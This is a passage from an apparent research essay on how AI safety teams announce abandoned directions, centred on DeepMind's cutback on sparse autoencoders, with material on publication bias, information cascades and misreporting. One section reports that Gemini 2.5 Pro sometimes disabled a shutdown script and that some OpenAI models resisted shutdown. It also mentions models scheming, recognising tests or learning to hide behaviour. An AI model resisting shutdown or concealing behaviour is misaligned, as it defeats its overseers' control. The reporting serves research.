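Psychologists have tested the fear of losing status with hypothetical cases. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, recruited 281 published scientists, mostly through psychology networks. Each read about another laboratory that had twice failed to reproduce a finding. Half, chosen at random, imagined that the finding was their own, and the other half imagined that it was someone else's. In some versions the original scientist then admitted online that they were probably wrong, and in others they insisted that the effect was real.

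The participants answered 15 questions about the damage to the original scientist's reputation, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher numbers meant more damage. Those who imagined the finding was their own predicted damage of 2.87 on average, while those who judged another scientist gave 2.24, so people seem to expect harsher treatment than they would give. Participants judging another scientist rated the damage lower when the scientist admitted the mistake (2.09) than when the scientist did not (2.38). Those who imagined themselves in that position expected admission to make almost no difference.

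The main comparison has a weakness. One group predicted how other scientists would behave, while the other reported how they themselves would behave, and people may overestimate how forgiving they are. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* notes that the fear of losing reputation may be partly justified.

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, tested a wider range of situations with 4,786 American adults. Participants rated a researcher who had published an interesting result, then rated the researcher again after learning what happened next. When someone else failed to reproduce the result, ratings of the researcher's ability and ethics fell slightly to moderately. When the researcher failed to reproduce it and published that failure, the ratings rose by 0.26 standard deviations for ability and 0.44 for ethics.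 Dismissing the failure lowered the ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations.

The closest parallel to silent abandonment was a researcher who published the result and moved on to other questions. This researcher received the worst ratings, down 0.50 for ability and 0.40 for ethics. A separate group of 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers but were more forgiving of moving on. They also thought a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to find and keep a job than one with boring but reliable results, even though most of them considered the second a better scientist. An honest announcement may therefore earn colleagues' respect without helping the researcher's career.

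Studies of retractions measure what scientists do rather than what they say they would do. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier papers of authors who had a single retraction with papers from the same field and year that had been gathering citations at a similar rate. The earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations per year if the authors had not reported the problem themselves, and had no statistically significant loss if they had. The retracted papers eventually lost more than 80% of their annual citations whether or not the authors had reported the problem.

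Honesty may not be what protected them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that authors may be more willing to report innocent errors, which other scientists would have forgiven anyway. The type of error does seem to matter. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an earlier analysis in which the loss to an author's other papers was 10% after a retraction in general and 20% after one for misconduct.

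All of this evidence concerns particular findings that turned out to be doubtful or wrong. A team that drops a research direction usually admits only that an uncertain approach has not worked out, which seems less embarrassing. The alignment teams that have made such announcements also already had strong reputations, so less well-known researchers may not be received as well.

### Publication bias

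Researchers also need publications, and negative results are harder to publish. This is one cause of publication bias, an excess of positive results in the published record that makes methods look better than they are.

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that the bias against publishing negative results is serious in their field. Most machine learning papers propose a method and test whether it predicts better than existing ones. Karl and colleagues call the result negative if the method is not significantly better. They say that papers showing an established method to be worse than people thought get published more often than papers on new methods that fail to beat the best existing ones. By this account, the DeepMind team, which tested a well-known tool, would have found it easier to publish in a journal or at a conference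 than Turner and Kurzeja, whose own new method had lost to prompting.

Karl and colleagues think these incentives discourage researchers from taking risks or carefully re-testing old methods. They support this mainly with argument and examples, and they admit to some frustration because reviewers had rejected their own papers for uncompetitive results. They want good papers with negative results to have a fair chance, though they do not want most papers to report such results. A few outlets already specialise in negative results, including the workshop *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, but an online journal for negative results in machine learning had published little in recent years.

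The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers from many fields about null results, meaning results that do not show the expected effect. According to *The benefits of sharing null results*, 85% said that sharing them was somewhat or very important, and 68% had used other people's. Far fewer had published their own in a journal. Only 1,228 respondents, about 11%, had submitted a paper based mostly on null results and had their most recent one accepted. (That figure leaves out people who shared results in other ways, and some respondents may have had no null results to share.)

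Those 1,228 authors were mostly satisfied. 20% reported a benefit to their career and 6% reported harm, while 20% thought their reputation had improved and 3% thought it had suffered. But people who chose to take a survey about null results may view them more favorably than other researchers do, and authors whose papers were rejected might have answered differently.

One American materials scientist described how announcing a dead end can reduce a paper's citations. The scientist had shown that only false positive results were keeping one area of coal research going. Work in the area nearly stopped, so although many people read the paper, few were left to write papers that might cite it. The paper still improved the scientist's reputation for careful work.

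The 85% who told Springer Nature that sharing is important were reporting their personal beliefs. In Bicchieri's terms, a norm also depends on what they think their colleagues believe and do. Researchers could all privately favour openness and still say nothing because each expects the others to keep quiet.

### The case for silence

Some teams keep quiet for reasons other than embarrassment. In November 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that most results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

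In *On MIRI's new research directions*, Bensinger (2018) shared MIRI's explanation on LessWrong, where readers quoted and debated it. MIRI's main worry was that alignment ideas could also help people make AI more capable, perhaps in ways nobody would foresee for five or ten years. It had also noticed that its researchers avoided whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, because they had not yet checked whether those ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI added that researchers concentrate better when they are not thinking about how their work will look to others, and compared this to start-ups that develop products in secret.

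Some people take the first worry much further and think researchers should keep nearly all their ideas about AI private, including interpretability findings. They argue that many more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it, so anything published will usually help the larger group more.

This argument has less force against announcing a dead end, because news that a method failed gives other developers little to build on. The news could still save them time, and a team that explains why it switched to a better method may reveal what that method is. A team can avoid revealing it by announcing the decision without the technical details, as MIRI did in 2020, but outsiders then cannot learn much from the failure.

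Readers who discussed MIRI's policy saw from the start that secrecy could hinder other researchers. Ben Pace thought it was a very bad strategy for building a research field, but a sensible one for an organisation concentrating on its own progress. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on a related subject, said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights. Another reader worried that future researchers would need to read MIRI's current work to prepare for joining it, and suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for one organisation to try the policy because the community would get data on the consequences. However, a secretive organisation controls much of that data.

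OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since telling a rival about a dead end can save the rival money. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which both society and the competing researchers prefer negative results to be published if competition is not too fierce. Much alignment research seems to meet this condition. Research on methods that would improve a commercial product is less likely to meet it, although Google DeepMind let Turner and Kurzeja publish the failure of a method meant to make Gemini more accurate.

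Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a laboratory is staying silent to avoid spreading a dangerous idea, to protect its products, or to avoid embarrassment.

### Preregistration and a new journal

If announcements depend too much on a team's goodwill, the field could try to make negative results public in other ways. One is preregistration, in which researchers record what they plan to test before they have results. If the project fails and they never write it up, the plan is still on record.

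*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* discusses a database linked to a journal that would promise to publish the results however they turned out. Researchers could see what others had tried, and future AI systems might learn from thousands of small experiments that no person would have time to read.

The proposal also lists serious problems with the database. Readers learn almost nothing from a failure unless the team was competent, so someone would have to check the quality of each project, and the people best able to do that may have better uses for their time. Private research would be missing. If the database left out dangerous research, the gaps might show newcomers where to find it. Researchers might also all follow the same few projects, though the database could equally keep them from all trying the same bad idea first. The author concludes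 that the database is probably not worth building, and suggests giving researchers small grants to write up negative results or having respected researchers publicly argue for doing so. Such public advocacy would directly affect what researchers think is expected of them.

Preregistration has not caught on in the wider field of machine learning, despite a workshop devoted to it. Karl and colleagues say this is partly because the field moves quickly, so researchers often have to change their plans.

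The Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal announced in 2026, offers another route. Its scope announcement, *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, says of negative results that "we would like more of them". Its examples are mostly theoretical: impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea where the researchers can state why they failed. At the time, the journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

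Most of the announcements discussed here would probably not qualify for the journal. Its editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset were deleted, and they will reject, without review, interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will also reject essays about research agendas unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The DeepMind notes combined an experiment on one family of models with a judgement about priorities, so they would be a poor fit. MIRI's failed project was closer to the journal's subject matter, but the editors ask for failures with an identifiable reason, and Soares could not say which of three explanations was correct.

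The journal could still make the negative results it does accept more useful. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, its organisers proposed paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and having one of them write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. Readers could learn from this summary how widely a negative result applies. However, the payments would go to reviewers, so they would not compensate authors for the work of writing up a failure.

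Jess Riedel, one of the journal's two managing editors, accepted that selective reporting is a broader problem than journals unfairly rejecting negative results. Researchers can also choose which experiments to mention, and a journal that welcomes failures cannot publish the ones that nobody submits. Riedel thought that a remedy would require preregistered experiments, and that journals would have to introduce the requirement together. One reason is that a journal acting alone might lose authors to journals without the requirement.

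## How an announcement changes what other researchers do

A researcher who hears that the DeepMind team has cut back its work on SAEs can read the team's notes and decide how far the results apply to their own project. They can also defer to the team, assuming that people with so much experience of SAEs have probably judged correctly, and drop SAEs without checking the evidence.

Deferring to the team is often sensible, because checking the evidence takes time and the team knows things it never published. But a researcher who defers knows only that the team moved on, while one who reads the evidence can see that it bears more on recognising known concepts than on discovering unknown ones, and can change course again if somebody finds a mistake in it. A researcher who stops working on SAEs out of deference adds no new evidence about them, though onlookers may think otherwise.

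It is hard to tell from outside whether other researchers are responding to the evidence in an announcement or to the standing of the team that made it. Much of the evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was public before March 2025, and Nanda (2024) had already assessed their performance and biggest problems in *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop. Yet Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that opinion seemed to turn when the DeepMind team published its disappointment with SAEs. If so, the team's standing probably had some effect beyond the evidence. However, the team's notes also collected scattered results, so some people may have first seen the evidence there.

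### How the news travels

Forum posts and talks are the quickest channels. Forum readers can examine the results and argue with the team, as Marks did, but a talk leaves less room for this. In a December 2025 talk about the team's new direction, Nanda said that SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. This fairly summarized the team's view, but listeners had to take most of it on trust.

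Citations spread the news more slowly, mostly among people who are still working on SAEs. *SplInterp* (2025), a paper on understanding and training SAEs better, cited the DeepMind notes within about two months. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which asks whether SAEs beat random baselines, also cites them. A citation shows that researchers knew about the announcement, but not that it changed their plans. The researchers it affected most may have stopped writing papers that would cite it.

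Newcomers usually choose from the projects a mentor is willing to supervise, so a mentor's change of mind can redirect their work before they have weighed any evidence. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the earlier popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and many enthusiastic young mentees. The DeepMind team has supervised projects at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, and its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes three of them. In one, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study why models make things up, and found latents that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. The other two did not centre on SAEs. One was about ways to stop a model learning an unwanted cue that appeared in all its training data, and the other was about what models learn when developers train them to reason.

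Teaching material can pass on the evidence without the announcement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing. It advises researchers who use SAEs to detect a known concept to compare the SAEs with ordinary probes that have the same information, and cites Kantamneni and colleagues in support. A student who follows this advice benefits from the negative results without needing to know that DeepMind changed its priorities.

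Funders may rely on summaries of the field. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety. The review is meant to help newcomers navigate the field and learn the standard criticisms of each approach. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the topics. A funder who used such a summary to judge a proposal would be deferring to reviewers who might themselves have deferred to a well-known team. But funders seldom explain publicly why they reject proposals, so outsiders would have trouble detecting any effect of an announcement on grants.

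### How an information cascade starts

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), the economist Abhijit Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts with a very slight preference for A. Ninety-nine of them then receive private evidence that B is better, and one receives equally good evidence for A. The person with evidence for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this, reasons that the first person's evidence cancels out their own, and chooses A because of the initial preference. The second person would have chosen A whatever their own evidence was, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. The same is true of everyone after them, so all 100 people end up in A.

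Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the same process in 1992 as an informational cascade, in which people follow earlier public choices and disregard their own evidence. Each person may be reasoning correctly, but the group wastes most of what its members know.

To apply this to research, suppose a method is equally likely to work or fail. Each researcher runs a small private test that gives the right answer two times in three, so a positive result doubles the odds that the method works and a negative one halves them. Researchers decide in turn whether to pursue the method, and they see earlier decisions but not earlier test results. They pursue it if it seems more likely to work than fail, and follow their own test if the evidence is evenly balanced.

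The first researcher follows their own test, so their decision reveals its result. The second researcher's decision also reveals their result, because if the two tests disagree, the evidence is balanced and the second researcher follows their own. If both stop, the third researcher knows that two tests were negative, which puts the odds that the method works at 1 to 4. A positive test would improve those odds only to 1 to 2, so the third researcher stops whatever their test shows, and so does everyone afterwards. When the method does work, a long enough line of researchers will still abandon it one time in five.

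If a respected team announces at the start that it is leaving the method, and everyone treats the announcement as being as much evidence as two negative tests, the first researcher is in the same position as the third was before.

| Researcher's own test | Chance the method works, without the announcement | Chance the method works, after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 33% |
| Negative | 33% | 11% |

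Every researcher stops working on the method, including those with positive results. After nine researchers have stopped, it may look as though ten teams have independently rejected the method, but the original announcement is still the only public evidence.

Sharing the nine test results could have changed the outcome. If the method works, the most likely result is six positive tests and three negative ones. Counting the announcement as two more negatives makes the total six positives and five negatives, which gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the method. In the cascade, the nine researchers always abandon the method. If they shared their results, they would keep it 65% of the time if it works and 4% of the time if it doesn't.

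If the announcement is only as strong as one negative test, a researcher with a positive result should regard the evidence as balanced and carry on. In that case, the cascade starts only because people overrate the announcing team's judgement.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also stressed that cascades are fragile. In this example, one published positive test would improve the odds from 1:4 to 1:2. The next researcher to get a positive result would then be back at even odds and would carry on, so private tests would again influence decisions.

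### When researchers care what others will do

A researcher may also give an announcement extra weight because other people will act on it. If most colleagues leave a method, it may become harder to find collaborators, reviewers and maintained software. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied this kind of situation in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, everyone tries to make a choice that suits the facts and is also close to what others choose. Each person has a private signal about the facts, and everyone sees the same public signal. The weight a person puts on the public signal is

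α / (α + (1 − r)β)

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private one, and r is how much the person cares about matching others, from 0 (not at all) to nearly 1 (almost exclusively).

Suppose a researcher's own evidence is twice as precise as an announcement (α = 1 and β = 2). A researcher who cares only about the facts gives the announcement a weight of one third, while one who cares equally about the facts and about matching others (r = ½) gives it a weight of one half. The announcement is equally informative in both cases, but the second researcher gives it more weight because they expect everyone else to have seen it.

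Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can leave the group worse off, because everyone makes the same mistake when the signal is wrong. In their model, this happens only if people care more about matching others than about the facts. Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that it also requires private evidence more than eight times as precise as the public signal, and few researchers are likely to have evidence that much better than DeepMind's. The result is therefore a better reason to expect people to overreact to announcements than to think teams should not make them.

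### Where these models fit badly

In an information cascade, people see what others chose but not why. The DeepMind team published its experiments and reasoning, so Marks could accept the measurements and still dispute the team's interpretation of them. The cascade model fits MIRI's 2020 announcement better, because outsiders could see little beyond the decision.

Researchers can also gain by disagreeing. Someone who shows that an unfashionable method works has fewer competitors and may get more credit than someone who confirms that it does not. The DeepMind team itself advised people to look for less explored subjects. In Morris and Shin's formula, a wish to differ from other researchers would make r negative. With r = −1 and the same precisions as before, the announcement's weight falls from one third to one fifth.

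Researchers also have more options than a single choice, made in turn, between pursuing a method and abandoning it. They can move from one use of SAEs to another, as the DeepMind team recommended, or publish a positive result while others are leaving. In October 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability company, published work with the technology company Rakuten on using SAE probes to detect personal information, a use close to the one that had disappointed DeepMind. In December the DeepMind team, whose announcement might have discouraged such work, called the result an "interesting counterpoint", while noting that SAEs still performed worse when all the data were in English.

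An announcement can also end an earlier cascade. Researchers may take up a popular method because others have, and keep quiet about their own disappointing results. In a comment on the December post, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability blamed a "genius worship culture" for letting one approach dominate for years. Many readers disagreed, but if the critic was even partly right, some of the earlier enthusiasm was deference too. A respected team that publishes its doubts could make it easier for others to do the same.

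### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader who learns from both an announcement and the papers behind it can easily become too confident by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the reader starts at even odds that SAEs will prove useful for some purpose, and the probing paper by Kantamneni and colleagues lowers the odds to 1 to 2. Suppose also that all the evidence behind the DeepMind notes, including the probing paper, should lower the odds to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. A reader who treats the notes as separate evidence counts the probing paper twice and arrives at 1 to 8, or 11%.

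The error can grow. If the reader then hears that three colleagues have left SAEs because of the notes, and halves the odds again for each one, the chance falls below 2%, even though nobody has run another experiment.

A reference list may not show that two works share some of the same evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) correctly cites the DeepMind notes and AxBench, the steering study by Wu and colleagues, as separate works. But poor steering results were among the DeepMind team's reasons for its decision, so a reader who treats the two entries as independent failures counts some of the evidence twice.

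The team's December post mentions the poor results on probing and unlearning again, so it isn't independent evidence for them. Its main new evidence about SAEs was that they had done no better than a simple steering vector when Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests.

### The December 2025 post

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team explained a much larger change than its decision about SAEs. It had aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, and it was giving that up to work on problems that seemed likely to help make very capable AI safe.

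The team regretted measuring its progress on SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations. After trying SAEs on practical tasks, it concluded that they were powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but that researchers who already knew what to study should usually build a dataset instead. It cut back on SAEs because they did not seem useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment", although it did not consider them useless.

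The team also explained why it doubted the larger goal of complete reverse-engineering. SAEs still left a significant part of a model's activations unexplained, with no sign that this part would shrink to nothing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment may not reveal what the disabled part did. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, which makes their behaviour harder to trace. Researchers had made some progress on networks designed to be interpretable from the start, but the team saw no sign that these would become cheap enough to use for the most advanced models.

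Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study. Some showed signs of scheming or recognising tests, and researchers had better ways to train models to have a known flaw. The team thought a partial understanding was already useful for investigating such behaviour.

In an example from the team's own work, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and was due to be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The researchers ended their investigation there, without using tools to examine the model's internals. The result does not apply to every model, since the research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's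 coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Based on such cases, the DeepMind team advised researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety and a proxy task for it that they can study today. Researchers should then try the simplest techniques, such as changing the prompt, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team advised people who prefer to follow their curiosity to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. It acknowledged that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic has succeeded with a different approach. That group uses proxy tasks mainly as a final check, and worries that focusing on them too early would get in the way. The DeepMind team thought this suited a group with excellent judgement and early access to new models, but did not expect most of its readers to be in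 that position.

In the post, the team called on more interpretability researchers to work this way, in universities as well as companies. It did not ask everyone to abandon reverse-engineering, which it described as "one bet among several", and its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field needed. The advice was about what the next researcher should work on, so it depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work. The team admitted that this was hard to tell for ambitious reverse-engineering. A reader could therefore accept the team's account of its own experience and still doubt that too few researchers were working this way.

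### Replies from people who kept the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gave a personal opinion, not OpenAI's. Gao still wanted to understand neural networks fully, for two reasons. First, full understanding makes it easier to choose between explanations that fit the same outward behaviour. Gao compared this to fixing a program with a debugger, which shows what the code is doing as it runs, instead of adding lines that print one clue at a time. Second, future AI may be very different from today's, and a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands may then stop working without warning.

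Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can look for a circuit, the small part of a network that carries out a task, and replace everything outside it with average values. If the model still does the task, the circuit explains a good deal of the behaviour. A well-known 2022 paper described a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for one simple behaviour. Gao's team had since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team had built new models that were easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers had studied an existing one.

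Gao noted that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, and took this to mean that the field has good measures and plenty of room to improve. Someone who shares the DeepMind team's doubts could instead take the zero scores as a sign that the goal is far away. Gao blamed slow progress partly on researchers' reluctance to publish results that look less impressive under a stricter test, and conceded that full understanding might be impossible, but thought the potential benefit justified the attempt.

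A commenter replied that no one could hold all the detail of an advanced AI system in their head, and that a more modest goal would hardly differ from the pragmatic one, but they liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. Another argued that ambitious work might remain useful for longer. If developers use a partial understanding to detect bad behaviour and then train the model until they no longer detect it, they may teach the model to hide the behaviour. A fuller understanding might let them correct the cause.

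David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability group, made a different case at the NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability and published it as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Bau compared the pragmatic researchers to Venetian glassmakers, whose lenses let people read, then described how Galileo turned a telescope on the sky although it had no practical use there. Bau argued that AI is the first example of thinking, other than the human mind, that people can take apart and inspect, so researchers should study it even without an application in mind. A reader objected that Galileo was trying to answer some of the great questions of his time rather than following idle curiosity. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is closer to the DeepMind team's advice, since Galileo had a definite question and an observation that could help answer it.

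The two sides had commented on each other's drafts before publication, Bau on the DeepMind team's post and Nanda on Gao's. Their disagreement continued after the first exchange. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a programme for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that would encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Unlike people in a cascade, at least some of the field responded to the announcement by arguing about it in public.

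### What happened to research on SAEs

The best available count comes from a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which sorts 138 studies by year and main topic. One study dates from 2023, and the rest are more recent.

| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing SAEs | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying latents | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| All other topics | 9 | 28 | 40 |
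| Total | 18 | 53 | 66 |

By these numbers, researchers kept working on SAEs, but the share of studies mainly about designing them fell from 28% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. Design is the part of the subject closest to what the DeepMind team deprioritised, and the team had recommended roughly this shift towards other topics. But the numbers are small, and 11 of the 2026 studies were about speech or images, compared with one the year before. Without those 11, the 2026 share would be 18%.

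Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that their table does not measure the growth of the field. They chose which studies to include and dated each one by the version they used, so a study that first appeared in 2024 and was published at a conference in 2025 counts as a 2025 study. Some of the 2025 studies must therefore have begun before the announcement. Counting SAE papers by the month they first appeared on the preprint site arXiv could better show whether the trend changed after March 2025.

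Even that count would miss a lot of research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for work on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning and found only 23 publications from 2024. They point out that much of the field's research appears on blogs and forums, which such databases do not list. If researchers close to the DeepMind team publish mostly on blogs and forums, a database could miss the people most likely to have followed the team's lead.

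Other signs suggest that SAE research continued. Arb Research still included the approach among the field's agendas in December 2025. In January 2026, Neuronpedia announced a collaboration with Google DeepMind and featured the Gemma Scope 2 tools, and in May it promised more SAEs. More than 600 people attended the 2025 NeurIPS workshop, so interest in mechanistic interpretability as a whole was strong, but attendance does not show how many worked on SAEs. The MATS projects in the December post do not show how common SAE work was either, because the team picked them to illustrate its advice.

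Even a sharp fall in SAE research after March 2025 would not show that the announcement caused it. The same negative results that persuaded the DeepMind team could have persuaded other researchers directly. Garriga-Alonso mentions further reasons for doubt. One research group had given up on SAEs because of its theory of how models represent concepts, and another study had found that a common way of interpreting latents worked about as well on untrained models as on trained ones. One commenter on the December post had publicly explained a move away from mechanistic interpretability almost a year earlier, before DeepMind's March statement. Reasoning models were also attracting attention and would presumably have drawn some people away from SAEs anyway.

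Conversely, although research on SAEs kept growing, it might have grown faster without the announcement. After discouraging some work on SAEs, DeepMind also made other work on them easier by releasing a large free collection of them.

Researchers could learn more by comparing people who had close ties to the DeepMind team with similar people who did not. They could also ask people who stopped working on SAEs what they had planned to do before March 2025 and what they had read before changing their minds. The answers would also help show how many learned from the evidence and how many simply deferred.

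## When a change of priorities is read as a final verdict

"We will do less of this for now" describes one team's plans, but readers can mistake it for "this does not work", a claim that, if true, means nobody should pursue the method. Dropping "for now" makes a pause sound permanent, and dropping "we" makes one team's choice among its own projects sound like advice to everyone. People who don't know the field may also confuse one method with the whole subject. In the DeepMind case, that mistake appeared in print within two months.

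### How the announcement changed as people retold it

Smith and colleagues published their notes on 26 March 2025. On 15 May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the field deserved far fewer resources. Two versions of their article are online with the same date but different opening sentences. In the newsletter version, Google DeepMind announced that it was deprioritizing "its work on mechanistic interpretability". In the website version (AI Frontiers, 2025), "Google DeepMind researchers" announced that they were deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders, "their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability". Neither version indicates which wording came first.

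The newsletter wording is wrong because the team had said it would move to other interpretability work, such as model diffing. The website wording names the right method but omits that the decision covered only fundamental research and only "for the moment". A later paragraph in both versions correctly connects the announcement with SAEs, so newsletter readers who reached it could have noticed the mismatch.

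The error makes the article's opening more dramatic, because Hendrycks and Hiscott then say that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability a month later, hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Two leading companies therefore appear, in the newsletter, to have reached opposite conclusions about the same field. There is no such contradiction in the website version, where a team at one company has cut back on one method and the head of another has praised the field as a whole.

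Researchers sympathetic to SAEs also shorten the announcement. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) write that the DeepMind team deprioritized SAE research in response to two papers with negative results. They name the right team and method but leave out the time limit, the word "fundamental" and the team's own experiment.

| Account | Who decided | What they would do less of | For how long |
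|---|---|---|---|
| The March notes | The interpretability team | Fundamental research on SAEs | "For the moment" |
| The paper defending SAEs | The interpretability team | Research on SAEs | Not stated |
| The article on the website | Google DeepMind researchers | Work on SAEs | Not stated |
| The article in the newsletter | Google DeepMind | Work on mechanistic interpretability | Not stated |

In the forum post *SAE vs. RepE*, a reader quoted the article's paragraph about SAEs and asked whether the criticism was valid "and focus should no longer be put into SAEs". The reader was inclined to disagree, and mentioned encouraging results such as Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened one SAE latent. The question had broadened to whether anyone should work on SAEs, although the DeepMind team had already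 said that it did not want everyone to stop.

A commenter replied that research on SAEs should continue, depending on the kind of research. The commenter thought that applying SAEs to yet another model without a baseline was less interesting than fixing their known defects or comparing them with strong alternatives. This is close to what the DeepMind team had recommended. The commenter also linked to the team's notes for the reader, who had learned of the announcement from a critic's summary.

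MIRI's 2020 announcement caused a different kind of confusion, because "agent foundations" had two meanings. A forum user wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee pointed out that MIRI used the phrase for a particular set of projects, on subjects such as decision theory. MIRI was still pursuing those projects, and was scaling back the separate research directions it had turned to in 2017. The user accepted this and explained that they had meant any research into the basic nature of agents. Anyone who saw only the first comment could have concluded that MIRI had dropped work its staff were still doing.

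### The argument from a poor record

Hendrycks and Hiscott could correct their opening sentence and keep nearly all of their argument, because they treat the DeepMind announcement as the latest of many disappointments and base their case on the whole record.

Their examples go back to 2015, when researchers introduced feature visualisation, a way of finding what activates individual neurons in an image classifier. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's decision, looked convincing until a 2020 paper found they barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. In 2021, researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used different text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months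 finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that carried out one task, and those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. SAEs are the most recent example.

A simple calculation shows how such a record can justify cutting investment even if there is an excuse for every failure. Suppose a funder starts with no idea how often new interpretability techniques succeed, and treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next technique succeeds is

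(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This probability is one half before any attempts and 1/7, or 14%, after five failures. If the funder counts only the four failures other than SAEs, it is 1/6, or 17%. So neither the DeepMind announcement nor an error in describing it makes much difference to the argument.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also give a reason to expect more failures. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may be only a paragraph long. An explanation that short has to leave out rare cases, and models often become dangerous in those cases. If they are right, the five failures have a common cause that would also affect a sixth technique.

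The calculation depends on what counts as a failure. If the funder counts SAEs as a success because they help researchers find things they did not expect, the record becomes one success in five and the estimate doubles to 29%. Hendrycks and Hiscott also chose their examples to illustrate disappointment, so the list is not a fair sample of the field. The terabytes point is much stronger against a complete explanation of a model than against a partial explanation of one strange behaviour.

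They would prefer more work on representation engineering, which interprets patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks has helped to develop. DeepMind's result somewhat supports this preference, because the linear probe that beat SAEs also uses a pattern across many activations. But in steering tests by Wu and colleagues, adding such a pattern to a model's activations also did much worse than prompting, a simple baseline.

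Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that "we should scale down the resources" for mechanistic interpretability and, for strategic purposes, "assume it will not work out". The first recommendation follows if the money has better uses. The second is a sensible planning rule, since a company should not make its safety depend on a tool that nobody has built yet, but it is not a finding that the research will fail. The article allows some exploration to continue, though a reader who remembers only the assumption, or the word "misguided" in the title, could easily take the article as a final verdict.

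### What happened to SAEs afterwards

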